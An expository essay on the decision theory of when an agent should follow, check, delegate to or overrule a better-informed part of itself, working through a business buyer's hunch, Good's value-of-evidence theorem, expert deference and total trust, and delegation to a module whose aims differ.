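# When an agent should follow or overrule a part of itself that knows more or can do more

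## What does it mean to overrule a better-informed part of oneself?

People sometimes receive advice from a part of themselves that they cannot fully inspect. An investor has a hunch that a company is in trouble, or a chess player sees that a move is wrong before she can work out why. The process behind the judgment may have drawn on information the person lacks. When it is rational to follow such advice is a question for decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), game theory and the philosophy of action.

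Suppose a woman is about to buy a small business. She has read the accounts, her lawyer has read the contract, and the price looks fair. The evening before she signs, she feels uneasy about the deal but can't say why. Perhaps the seller hesitated when she asked about a supplier, and she registered it unconsciously. Perhaps she slept badly. Some people act on much odder signals with a lot of money at stake. The investor George Soros treated the onset of acute pain as a sign that something was wrong in his portfolio, according to a 2014 *Irish Times* profile quoted in The Reformed Broker's *What you’re not hearing about George Soros today*.

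The buyer is the *agent* because she makes the decision and her interests are at stake. Her *interests* are what is in fact good for her, which may differ from what she wants or judges best. Her unease comes from a *module*, a part of the agent that produces recommendations by a process she cannot fully inspect. (Other writers use the words subagent, daemon or system.) Its advice is not to sign. The module's *information access* is what it can observe or compute that she cannot, such as, perhaps, the seller's hesitation. *Reach* is the set of actions or decision problems open to a party. A module's reach may extend beyond the agent's. The buyer can sign, refuse or phone the supplier, but the process behind her unease can quicken her pulse, which she cannot do at will.

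A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the buyer's credence that the business is sound is 0.7. A sound business would be worth 100 to her, and an unsound one would cost her 150. Signing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25, and walking away has an expected utility of 0, so leaving the unease aside, she should sign.

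### Follow, override, check or delegate

The buyer *follows* the module's advice when she does what it recommends while keeping the right to do otherwise. She needs some reason to think that its recommendations correlate with good results for her.

The buyer *overrides* the recommendation when she declines it after receiving it and acts on her own assessment. That assessment has to take her unease into account, because the fact that she felt it is evidence.

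To *check* is to postpone the choice and look for some of the missing information. This takes time, money and a question to ask, and an agent can't get that question from a feeling of unease if it can't tell what the unease is about.

To *delegate* is to let the module decide and give up the right to override it in that case. This is hard to do within one person, because the buyer can always change her mind. She needs an external arrangement, such as instructing her lawyer to call off the deal if she reports any unease in the morning.

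Economists have studied the same four responses in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate look for a project, and at the start neither knows what any project would pay. The boss learns the payoffs with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)*; the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own best project, worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, she rubber-stamps his proposal, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his favourite project serves her. Her expected payoff is

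*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*.

Each small increase in the boss's chance of being informed is therefore worth *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit of probability, before subtracting the effort of checking. Checking is most worthwhile when the subordinate is often ignorant or when his preferences differ greatly from hers. A boss who stays uninformed can still overrule him, but it is rational for her not to, since a project she picked blindly could be much worse than his.

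This model fits the buyer's case only in part. Her unease is what Aghion and Tirole call "soft" information, which the recipient cannot verify and can treat only as a suggestion. But one of the main gains they find in delegation is that a subordinate has more reason to gather information when the boss cannot overrule them, and that gain has no obvious counterpart in a hunch.

### A rational choice can turn out badly

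Whether the buyer chooses rationally depends on the information she has when she chooses. The philosopher Donald Davidson wrote in *A Unified Theory* that a person who acts in accord with Bayesian decision theory, on which a rational agent maximises expected utility given her credences, is doing "the best he can by his own lights". If the buyer's credence of 0.7 is accurate, three in ten such purchases fail, so she may sign and lose money even though she chose well. Equally, someone who makes a fortune after ignoring a kind of unease that has nearly always preceded trouble was lucky.

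So one outcome is weak evidence about whether to heed a module. A long run of outcomes is better evidence if it includes the times when the module gave no warning.

### Mistake, other aims, harm

A person who objects to a module's advice may have any of three complaints in mind, and they call for different evidence.

She may think that the advice is *mistaken*, that the business is sound, and that the unease came from a bad night's sleep. The relevant evidence for this complaint is how accurate the module has been in the past.

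The agent may think that the module *serves another aim*. Suppose it responds to the risk of embarrassment but hardly at all to the risk of loss. It could then be perfectly accurate about embarrassment and still recommend against a purchase that is good for her. The *difference of aims* is the gap between what a module's recommendations promote and what is good for the agent. The informed subordinate in the model above makes no mistakes about payoffs but sometimes recommends a project because it suits him better.

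Or she may think that it *harms* her, meaning that acting on it leaves her interests worse off than if she had acted without the advice. Mistaken advice can be harmless, as when it leads her to refuse a sound business and she finds a better one a month later. Advice that serves another aim, such as avoiding embarrassment, can even do her good if embarrassing deals are mostly bad deals too. And an accurate warning given on her behalf can harm her if it makes her too nervous to negotiate a lower price.

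### "It knows more" and "it is only a part of me"

One argument for obeying a better-informed module is simply that it knows more. The philosopher David Estlund, in Cato Unbound (2006), called a political version of this reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. He was disputing with Bryan Caplan over giving economists more political power, and his reply to the expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *On Bosses* (2006), he added that he did not mean the question rhetorically and that in some cases it has a satisfactory answer.

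Estlund resists rule by experts because reasonable citizens could doubt the experts' standing. That reason does not carry over to the buyer, who has no fellow citizens inside her to satisfy and wants to know whether doing what the module recommends is good for her. The module's greater knowledge is not enough to show that it is. Its recommendations must also promote her interests, and its extra information must outweigh whatever she knows and it does not (for example, that the seller has just lost his father and hesitates at every question). The formal condition is demanding. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) states that delegating to an expert who shares one's payoffs is at least as good as choosing for oneself in every decision problem only under *total trust*, which means that if one learns that the expert expects a quantity to be at least *t*, one also expects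 it to be at least *t*.

I have the right to overrule a part of myself because it is only a part of me, but that doesn't mean I know how to use that right well. An uninformed boss also has the right to decide, and she uses it best by signing what her better-informed subordinate puts in front of her.

The argument also assumes that the buyer's deliberate judgement is her own in a way that the unease is not. Both come from processes in her that she cannot fully inspect. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks what happens if a person treats the outputs of her own faculties as she treats other people's beliefs, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. It then seems that she cannot reasonably trust her own convictions over someone else's unless she already has reason to think she is more likely to be right. White then suggests, on probabilistic grounds,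 that this predicament may be less bad than it seems. Even so, the buyer has no reason to rank a judgement above the unease merely because the judgement is hers.

### Can a part of a mind be an adviser?

Talk of advice may seem to assume a little person inside the buyer who knows and wants things. Some writers do model minds in roughly that way. Kaj Sotala's *Sequence introduction*, the first in a series of posts on multiagent models of mind, calls the picture of a person as one agent with one set of beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that fails when the details beneath it affect behaviour. His *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* draws on a neuroscientific model in which brain systems send competing bids for action to the basal ganglia, a region that helps select actions, until one bid dominates. In this model, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement,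 is a disagreement among parts over what to do.

Sotala also quotes a story from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem and kept himself going by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, although the rival had never been interested in that kind of problem. He could not simply order himself to stay awake, so he made himself angry, much as one might provoke another person.

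In economics, dual-self models split a person into a patient long-run self and a short-run self. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, claim that one simple such model explains several puzzles, including why people's plans seem to change merely because time has passed. How well the model fits depends on how the modeller describes the two selves. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self‐Control*, found that the standard version, whose short-run self cares only about the current period, is excessively sensitive to timing, because adding periods in which nobody can act changes its predictions. The problem disappears if the short-run self also cares about the near future. A model that needs this kind of adjustment can still be useful, but it is weak evidence that two selves exist.

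*Why Subagents?* offers a more abstract argument. Someone might refuse to swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, but trade either for a pizza with both. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, because she isn't indifferent between the first two pizzas but prefers to keep whichever she has. A committee of two can represent them exactly if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and every trade needs both votes. According to the post, such a committee can represent any consistent set of preferences. This shows that a person's choices can look like a committee's, but not that she contains one. The argument also explicitly leaves out uncertainty, which is the buyer's whole difficulty.

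The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett hold that talk of this kind rests on a confusion. Schaal (2005), reviewing their book in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, reports their central charge that neuroscientists commit the mereological fallacy (mereology is the logic of parts and wholes) by ascribing to the brain psychological concepts that make sense only for whole animals. Smit and Hacker (2026) write in *The Mereological Fallacy* that it is the human being "who thinks and reasons, wants and decides". On this view, the buyer's module has no beliefs about the seller and no aims of its own.

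Daniel Dennett takes the other side. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes him as holding that one can explain behaviour by treating the brain as if it had beliefs and aims, so long as the attributions become simpler and simpler. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter on the same dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards.

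Davidson held a position between these. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* he observed that one person's desire can cause another's act without being a reason for it. For example, someone who wants you to enter his garden grows a beautiful flower there, and you walk in for a closer look. Davidson thought we must suppose that something similar happens within one mind, between "quasi-independent structures", to explain irrationality. But he denied that such a structure has to contain a little agent. Edmund Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004), argues that the example doesn't support even this much division. The desire in the flower case works indirectly, through your noticing the flower, and a desire can work just as indirectly inside an undivided mind. Henden disputes only the claim that we *must* divide the mind, and leaves open whether dividing it is sometimes a useful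 way to describe it.

### A correlated signal is enough

The buyer can make her decision without waiting for the philosophers to agree. Suppose that she has felt this kind of unease before 60 per cent of the bad deals in her life and before 20 per cent of the sound ones, and that this deal is like those. Her credence that the business is sound should then fall from 0.7 to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44.

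Signing now has an expected utility of about −41, so she should walk away. About 44 in every 100 deals she refused for this reason would have been sound, but refusing them would still have been rational. A phone call that settled for certain whether the deal is sound would be worth up to 44 units of utility to her.

With these payoffs, she should sign whenever her credence that the deal is sound is above 0.6. Her unease should therefore change her mind only if it is at least about 1.6 times as common before bad deals as before sound ones. If the correlation is weaker, she should override the unease.

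The calculation uses only how often the unease occurs before deals of each kind, so the module does not need to have beliefs or aims. Sotala allows that one can view subagents as passive, for instance as sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. The complaint about aims still applies if the module is passive, because it concerns what the recommendations promote, and a signal can track embarrassment without wanting anything.

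The calculation needs both frequencies, and stories about hunches seldom include them. Soros's son recalled that his father would change his position on the market when his back went into spasm, and that the theories his father gave to explain his moves were at least half nonsense. Neither man reported how often the pain came while the portfolio was in order, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the pain was informative.

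The dispute over agency does matter to the buyer in one respect. Henden attributes to David Pears a stronger view than Davidson's, on which parts of a mind are rational centres of agency that make plans and manipulate the rest. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not anyone heeds it, but if the buyer's module were an agent of this kind, its warnings might change once she began to discount them. Its past warnings would then no longer be a safe guide to the next one.

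## When should better information settle the matter?

Suppose for now that the module shares the agent's aims and differs from her only in what information it can access. It recommends whatever has the highest expected utility for her, given its information. The agent then needs to know whether relying on information she doesn't have herself can ever make her choices worse.

### Free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard answer in 1967. He proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Evidence is free if looking at it costs nothing and leaves the value of her options unchanged. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

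The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets it out step by step. Suppose the evidence could turn out in several ways. An agent who chooses without looking must pick one act to cover all of them. The expected utility of that act is an average of what it would be worth after each finding, so the best she can do is the maximum of several averages. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each finding, which gives her the average of several maxima. The average of the maxima is never smaller:

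max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *Cr*(*Eₖ*) *EU*(*Aⱼ* | *Eₖ*) ≤ Σ*ₖ* *Cr*(*Eₖ*) max*ⱼ* *EU*(*Aⱼ* | *Eₖ*),

where *Cr*(*Eₖ*) is her credence that the finding will be *Eₖ*, and *EU*(*Aⱼ* | *Eₖ*) is the expected utility of act *Aⱼ* after that finding.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a small example, which we simplify by giving the module the same aims as the agent. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. The agent gets whatever it holds if she opens it, and 0 if she leaves it shut. Without advice, she expects (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 from opening, so she opens it. Her module has access to one value that the box does not hold, and advises her based on that.

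| Value the module can rule out | Values left | Mean | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | 5.5 | Open |
| 3 | −5 or 8 | 1.5 | Open |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | −1 | Leave shut |

Each row is equally likely. An agent who follows the advice expects (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or about 2.33, which is a third of a unit more than she expects when acting alone.

Half of the module's warnings are wrong. When it advises against opening the box, the box is as likely to hold 3 as −5, so by leaving it closed she is as likely to give up a gain of 3 as to avoid a loss of 5. Each warning is therefore worth 1 to her on average, and she gets one a third of the time. If she counted only how many warnings were correct, she would find the module no better than a coin flip and might stop listening to it, even though its warnings were making her money.

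*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) defines the value of information as expected utility with the information minus expected utility without it. All of the value in the box example comes from the third row, because the agent would have opened anyway in the other two. The paper finds the same pattern in insurance. If a person's risk is so low that she buys no cover, a small piece of information about that risk is worth nothing, because she still won't buy any.

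Unlike the findings in Good's proof, a hunch does not give the agent a definite fact. The buyer in our earlier example becomes less confident that the business is sound, but she could not write down what she has learned. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to such cases, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising credences when experience makes something more or less likely without making it certain. Free information still never has negative expected value for an agent who revises by that rule.

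### Which source is better informed?

Good compared having evidence with not having it, while another statistician, David Blackwell, compared sources of evidence with each other in the early 1950s. He proved that one source is at least as useful as another to every agent in every decision problem if and only if someone with only the first source's output could reproduce the second's by adding noise or discarding detail.

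In the box example, anyone who knows which value the module has ruled out can work out its advice, but the advice to open doesn't reveal whether the module ruled out −5 or 3. The ruled-out value is therefore the better source in Blackwell's sense. Knowing it adds nothing in the original problem, since the advice already picks the best act. Now suppose leaving the box shut pays 2, but the module still gives the advice that suited the old payoff. An agent with only the advice expects 3. An agent who knows the ruled-out value leaves the box shut when that value is 3 and expects about 3.17. A bare recommendation can therefore be worth less than the information behind it when the agent's circumstances have changed.

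Blackwell's comparison leaves many pairs of sources unranked. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, and an agent can open it or leave it shut. One module can detect whether it holds −5, and another can detect whether it holds 8. If leaving it shut is worth 0, the agent expects about 3.67 with the first module and about 2.67 with the second. If leaving it shut is worth 5, she expects about 5.33 with the first and 6 with the second. So "it knows more than I do" can be true for one decision and false for the next, even if neither party learns anything in between.

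### Evidence that isn't free after all

Good's theorem has conditions, and Schwarz gives several cases in which they fail. Suppose you would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you like the suspense, and someone offers you a plot summary first. Once you read the summary you will prefer the biography, so you should refuse it and read the novel. Knowing who the villain is spoils the book, whoever it is. The standard proof leaves this out because it treats you as learning only the answer, and not also that you now know it. An accurate warning can harm the buyer in the same way, by making them too nervous to bargain.

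In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. A bystander who saw her do it writes down which box has the money and hands you the note, which you are 90 per cent confident is right. If you leave the note unread, you will certainly get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff drops to $0.90. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent weighs only what her acts bring about.) The note is quite reliable, but your uninformed choice is more reliable, because the psychologist put the money in the box you would choose without evidence.

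*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points to a more common failure of Good's argument, which requires that the agent's acts not change the probabilities of the relevant states. That condition often isn't met in games against other people, and extra information can then lower expected utility.

All of these conditions hold in the box example. They also hold well enough for the buyer, provided her unease doesn't show on her face when she negotiates.

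### Copying an expert

If a module is better informed, the agent might copy its credences. *Reflection* is the principle that an agent who learns an expert's credences should adopt them. It gives the right result for the box, because the module knows everything the agent knows about the box plus one more thing. If the module expects −1 from opening it, she should expect −1 too.

Reflection fails when an expert is unsure whether it is the expert. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) describes a case with three scientists, where you want to defer to whichever is the most accurate. Each has a credence of 0.8 that he or she is the most accurate, and 0.1 for each of the others. Suppose you learn that the most accurate scientist has a credence of 0.8 that scientist 1 is the most accurate. Only scientist 1 has that credence, so you can now be certain that it is scientist 1. But Reflection requires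 you to adopt a credence of 0.8. No coherent set of credences can satisfy Reflection here, although deferring to the most accurate scientist seems sensible.

In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow shows that an agent hardly ever avoids this problem by learning an expert's opinion on only one question, which is all a module usually gives her, instead of everything the expert thinks. Haim Gaifman gives an exception in which three possibilities are arranged in a circle. Whichever is true, the expert divides its credence equally between that one and the next. An agent who thinks the three equally likely can copy any single credence she learns, but not the whole set, because the whole set would reveal which possibility is true. Gallow proves that circles of this kind, of any size, are the only cases in which an agent can copy an expert one proposition at a time but not wholesale. He concludes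 that the difference does not matter for philosophical purposes.

Some philosophers have repaired Reflection by having one adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This allows for self-doubt, but Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object in *Deference Done Better* that it allows too much. Suppose that either *a* or *b* is true, and that the expert always gives the true one a credence of only 0.2. If this expert learned its own credences, it would know which one was true, so the repaired principle counts it as worthy of deference. But an agent who let it choose between even-money bets of 1 on *a* and on *b* would lose 1 every time, whereas an agent with a credence of 0.5 in *a* would expect to break even by always betting on *a*.

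### Trusting an expert with decisions

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. On their account, you defer to an expert if you would rather have every decision you face made on the expert's credences than on your own. They prove that you have this preference exactly when you totally trust the expert. Total trust means that whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least a certain amount, your own estimate is then at least that amount too.

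One direction of the proof starts by supposing that total trust fails. Then there is some gamble whose payout you would expect to be less than, say, 10, even after learning that the expert expects at least 10. Now suppose the expert must choose between this gamble and a fixed payment just under 10. The expert will take the gamble whenever it expects at least 10, and in those cases you would expect to do better with the fixed payment. In the remaining cases the expert takes the payment, so the result is the same as if you had taken it yourself. You would therefore rather take the payment than let the expert choose.

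The definition has to cover quantities of every kind, because trusting an expert about propositions is not enough. That kind of trust means that whenever the expert is confident of something, even on a supposition, you become at least as confident. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which it fails. An agent gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which is true. The expert's credences meet the test for propositions, and they favour the gamble whichever possibility is true. But the agent's expected payoff from following the expert and gambling is −0.26, so she expects to do better by deciding for herself, even though she trusts the expert about every proposition.

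Total trust is possible even when the expert doubts itself. Suppose an agent is unsure whether *a* or *b* is true. If *a* is true, the expert has a credence of 0.9 in *a*, and if *b* is true, it has a credence of 0.8 in *b*. She can't adopt either credence as her own, because learning it would tell her which one is true. She would still let the expert make any decision that depends on *a* or *b*, since its credences are closer to the truth than hers in both cases.

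*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* accepts that total trust rarely holds in practice, but an agent making one choice needs much less. To follow the module about the box, she only has to see that 2.33 is more than 2.

### Trust without copying

An agent can trust a forecaster completely on some subject and still have good reason to overrule her. The post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who gives one of four forecasts.

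| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing from Alice, the agent's credence in rain is 40 per cent. If the agent learns only that Alice's forecast is 75 per cent or higher, her credence rises to 75 per cent, as total trust requires. If she learns that the forecast is exactly 75 per cent, her credence rises only to 70 per cent. According to the post, she should let Alice decide any bet on rain rather than rely on her own prior credence, but she does better by hearing the forecast and using her own revised credence.

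The post doesn't cover when the two estimates lead to different choices, but this is easy to derive. Suppose a bet pays *x* if it rains and costs *y* if it doesn't. It is worth taking when the probability of rain is above the break-even point *y*/(*x* + *y*). So the agent should override Alice's 75 per cent with its own 70 per cent when the break-even point is between 70 and 75 per cent, and otherwise do what Alice would do.

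Take a bet that wins 27 and loses 73, with a break-even probability of 0.73. On a forecast of 75 per cent Alice would accept. The agent, who knows that it rains on only 70 per cent of such days, expects 0.7 × 27 − 0.3 × 73 = −3 from accepting, and should decline. Her expected payoffs before any forecast arrives are these:

- If she ignores Alice, she declines the bet and gets 0.
- If she delegates to Alice, who accepts on forecasts of 100 and 75 per cent, she expects 0.8.
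- If she hears the forecast and keeps the right to override it, she accepts only at 100 per cent and expects 1.8.

The agent does better by delegating than by deciding alone, even on a bet where Alice's most common reason to accept is a bad one. But the right to override is worth more than half of what the agent could gain on this bet.

She should use that right only in a narrow range of cases. When she hears 75 per cent, overriding saves her at most 5 per cent of the sum of *x* and *y*, and nothing if the break-even point lies outside the gap. The business buyer's break-even point is 60 per cent, so correcting a module's 75 per cent to 70 would make no difference, and she should sign.

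When the gap is wider, it is rational to override more often. In another example from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, an expert's credence in rain is always 0.6 or 0.4, and the agent is sure that it rains whenever the expert's credence is 0.6 and stays dry whenever it is 0.4. She would let this expert decide any bet on rain rather than rely on her own credence of 0.5. But if a ticket costs 0.90 and pays 1 if it rains, the expert turns it down even with a credence of 0.6. An agent who knows that the expert's credence is 0.6 should buy the ticket, since she is sure to gain 0.10. The expert is underconfident, and she can correct for that without knowing anything about the weather.

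One reader of *Local Trust* objected that the agent seems to be a better expert on Alice's calibration than Alice is. The reply was that this is true, with some subtlety, because Alice is an expert on rain and not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. People are often in the agent's position with respect to their hunches. The buyer can't tell what set off her unease, but she may know that she always feels uneasy before spending a lot of money. Learning how reliable her unease is, when she can't inspect the process behind it, is a separate problem discussed later.

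Trust may also be limited to one subject. The post's example is a weather service that starts forecasting share prices. Nobody should trust those forecasts merely because its rain forecasts are good. Similarly, the buyer could have excellent reason to trust her unease about people but no reason to trust it about interest rates.

### Should the module's opinion replace the agent's reasons?

The correction from 75 to 70 per cent requires the agent to keep using what she knows after she hears the forecast. Some philosophers think she should set that knowledge aside. Linda Zagzebski holds that when I recognise someone as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something replaces my other reasons for and against it. Jennifer Lackey and others reply that an authority's opinion, however weighty, is one more piece of evidence to be combined with the rest.

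The main argument for replacement comes from Joseph Raz, who was writing about authority in general. Suppose I make more mistakes than the authority on a range of questions. If I formed my own opinion first and then gave the authority's view some extra weight, I would still contradict it on some questions, and on those I would keep making mistakes at my old, higher rate. To do as well as the authority, I have to let its judgement replace mine altogether. Philosophers call this the track-record argument.

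An invented example shows how much accuracy an agent can lose by overruling a better-informed module. Suppose the module is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the agent about 60 per cent, with independent errors and both answers equally likely beforehand. Out of every 100 questions, they will disagree on an average of 44, with the module right on 32 of those and the agent on 12. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right on 70 per cent of all questions, compared with 80 per cent if she always sides with the module.

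Arnon Keren and Lackey reply by suggesting ways to improve on the authority's record. Keren suggests that the agent suspend judgement in some of the cases where she and the authority disagree, and Lackey suggests that she defer unless she is certain that the authority is wrong. Both suggestions require the agent to have some way to pick out the authority's errors. If she picks disagreements at random, she will reject more correct answers than wrong ones. If she can reliably find the errors, she is a better judge of those questions than the authority, so the track-record argument does not apply to them.

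I think this rejoinder succeeds when the agent has only her own verdict to go on. It fails when she has a particular fact that the module lacks. The buyer's unease lowered her credence that the deal was sound from 0.7 to 0.44. Suppose she then learns that the seller has just lost his father, and that dealing with bereaved people makes her uneasy equally often whether the deal is good or bad. If the bereavement has no bearing on the business itself, her credence should return to 0.7, and she should sign. Her module may still be the better judge of sellers in general. Adam Elga proposes that in such cases one should adopt the opinion the expert would have if it also had one's extra evidence. The buyer could ask a human adviser for that opinion, but she can't question a feeling of unease, so she has to make the adjustment herself.

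Even her bare verdict can affect what she should do. In the example with 80 and 60 per cent, if the module answers yes and the agent answers no, the probability of yes is 32/44, or about 73 per cent, rather than 80. On an even-money bet she should still follow the module, as Raz would advise. On a bet with a break-even probability of 75 per cent, she should accept if she goes by the module's answer alone, but decline if she also counts her own. Replacing her answer with the module's therefore leads her to the right choice in most cases, but can mislead her when the choice is close.

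Good's theorem supports the same conclusion. The agent's own reasons are evidence she already has, and an agent who revises her credences correctly can't raise her expected utility by ignoring them. Replacement can at best match the result of weighing everything, and it does so when the module has already taken account of all she knows, as with the box.

But the theorem assumes an agent who weighs her evidence properly. Someone who gives her own opinions too much weight might be right 70 per cent of the time when she could have been right 80 per cent of the time. She would do better by always siding with the module. The case for replacement is strongest as advice to people who know they overweight their own opinions.

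### When the agent's credences are vague

So far the agent has had a precise credence about everything, including how often her unease accompanies bad deals, but agents often lack precise credences. Some theorists represent an agent with *imprecise* credences by a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and Good's theorem fails for such agents.

Molinari explains the failure with a puzzle from Roger White. Jack has a coin that you know is fair. He knows whether some claim *A* is true, but you have no idea, so your credence in *A* covers the whole range between 0 and 1. He paints over both sides of the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes "*A*" on one side and "not *A*" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. You can bet on the toss, winning $100 for heads and losing $90 for tails. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the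 bet has an expected value of $5. Suppose you then see the coin land with "*A*" facing up. It has landed heads if and only if *A* is true, so your credence in heads spreads to the whole range between 0 and 1. The same happens if it lands with "not *A*" facing up. So before the toss, when you think the bet is good, you can already be sure that looking at the coin will leave you with no definite opinion about it.

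A common rule for imprecise credences lets an agent take any option unless some alternative is better according to every probability function in her set. After looking at the free evidence, she may either bet or not. One way of extending the rule to a series of choices even lets her pay a small sum not to look. But Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele showed that a rule of this type also always permits looking at free evidence.

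Molinari grants that imprecise agents may sometimes pay to avoid evidence, but argues that they can still value it, in the sense that they defer to their better-informed selves. He adapts total trust to sets of probabilities. A gamble is desirable if every probability function in the set gives it a positive expected value, and you defer to an expert if, for every gamble, you find it desirable on the supposition that the expert does. He proves that an agent always defers in this sense to the self she would be after learning which of several exclusive possibilities is true, provided she has ruled none of them out beforehand. This holds for the coin too, because after looking you would find neither the bet nor its reverse desirable, so your later self would make no judgement for you to disagree with now.

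This protects the idea that a better-informed self deserves deference, but it doesn't restore Good's guarantee about choices. How much that matters depends on how the agent decides. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent who judges options by the lowest expected value that any function in her set gives them. Free information can't hurt her if she can commit to ignoring it, but it can if she has to act on it. If you could commit to betting on Jack's coin whatever you saw, you would keep the $5. Without that commitment, you would look, find that the bet's lowest expected value had fallen almost to −$90, and decline it. Molinari thinks there are independent reasons to reject such a cautious rule.

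A buyer who does follow it, and has no idea whether her unease is more common before bad deals than before sound ones, has a reason to plan ahead. The evening before, signing is worth 25 to her, and she can secure that value by committing to sign however she feels in the morning. She has to bind herself before the feeling arrives, because afterwards her rule may require her to walk away.

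## What if the module's aims differ from the agent's?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also considers a module that knows more than the agent but has different aims. The box again holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance, and the module still knows one value that the box does not hold. Opening the box now gives the module either 4 more than the agent or 3 less, with equal chance, and the agent doesn't know which. If the box stays shut, both get 0.

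A module that adds 4 is too eager to open the box, and one that subtracts 3 is too cautious.

| Value the module can rule out | Agent's mean payoff from opening | Advice if the module adds 4 | Advice if the module subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Open | Open |
| 3 | 1.5 | Open | Leave shut |
| 8 | −1 | Open | Leave shut |

The six combinations are equally likely, so an agent who delegates expects

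(5.5 + 5.5 + 1.5 + 0 − 1 + 0)/6 = 23/12,

or about 1.92. If she ignores the module and opens the box, she expects 2, so she should not delegate. A module that shared her aims would have brought her 2.33. The difference of aims has therefore cost her everything the module's information was worth, and slightly more. The paper reaches the same verdict with a scoring rule of its own, although the gain it prints for the module omits some entries from its own table.

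Suppose the agent listens to the advice but keeps the right to override it. When the module advises her to leave the box shut, she can infer that it is the cautious kind and that it has ruled out either 3 or 8. The box is then worth (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25 to her on average. That is much less than the 2 she expected beforehand but more than 0, so she should open the box. She can therefore take full account of a better-informed adviser's recommendation and still rationally do the opposite. She only needs to know how the module's aims might differ from hers, not anything about the box that the module doesn't know.

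The case for overriding the module is narrow. If she got 1 for leaving the box shut and the module gave the same advice as before, she should follow it, since 1 is more than 0.25. She would then expect 2.25, compared with 2 from always opening the box.

A difference of aims does no damage unless it changes a recommendation. If the module added 0.9 to every payoff from opening, or subtracted 1.4, it would give the same advice about this box as an unbiased module. Finding out the module's bias would not always help. If the agent knew that it added 4, she would learn nothing from its advice, because it would recommend opening every time. If she knew that it subtracted 3, the payoff from opening would still average 0.25 when it advised leaving the box shut. Knowing which value the module has ruled out would help, because she could then leave the box shut only when that value was 8, and expect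 2.33 again.

### Delegating every decision

By the paper's Theorem 3.4, an agent is willing to delegate every decision in advance if and only if a very demanding condition holds. Whenever she would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the module believes and values, the module must strictly prefer it too. This must hold for every pair of acts and every module she thinks she might have.

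The condition concerns the agent's preferences after she learns what the module believes, so the module may know much that she doesn't. Its utilities can be larger or smaller than hers, but the two must rank acts the same way. A module that valued everything exactly twice as much, for example, would give the same ranking. The theorem also implies that if the module thinks one event more probable than another, the agent must find it at least as probable once she knows the module's beliefs and values.

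Nothing weaker will do, because a single disagreement is enough to create a decision the agent should not delegate. Suppose that if the agent learned her module was of a certain kind, she would prefer act *a*, while a module of that kind would choose act *b*. Now suppose she faces a choice between two new acts. If the module is of that kind, the first gives her *a* and the second gives her *b*. If it isn't, both give her the same thing. A module of that kind will choose the second act, so the agent would do better by choosing the first herself.

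The proof makes three assumptions. First, the module is certain of its own beliefs and values. This excludes the self-doubting experts of the last section, whom an agent could totally trust without copying. Second, a module that is indifferent between two acts might choose either. Third, the agent can face the artificial decisions that the proof constructs, where a single option can lead to different acts depending on what the module is like.

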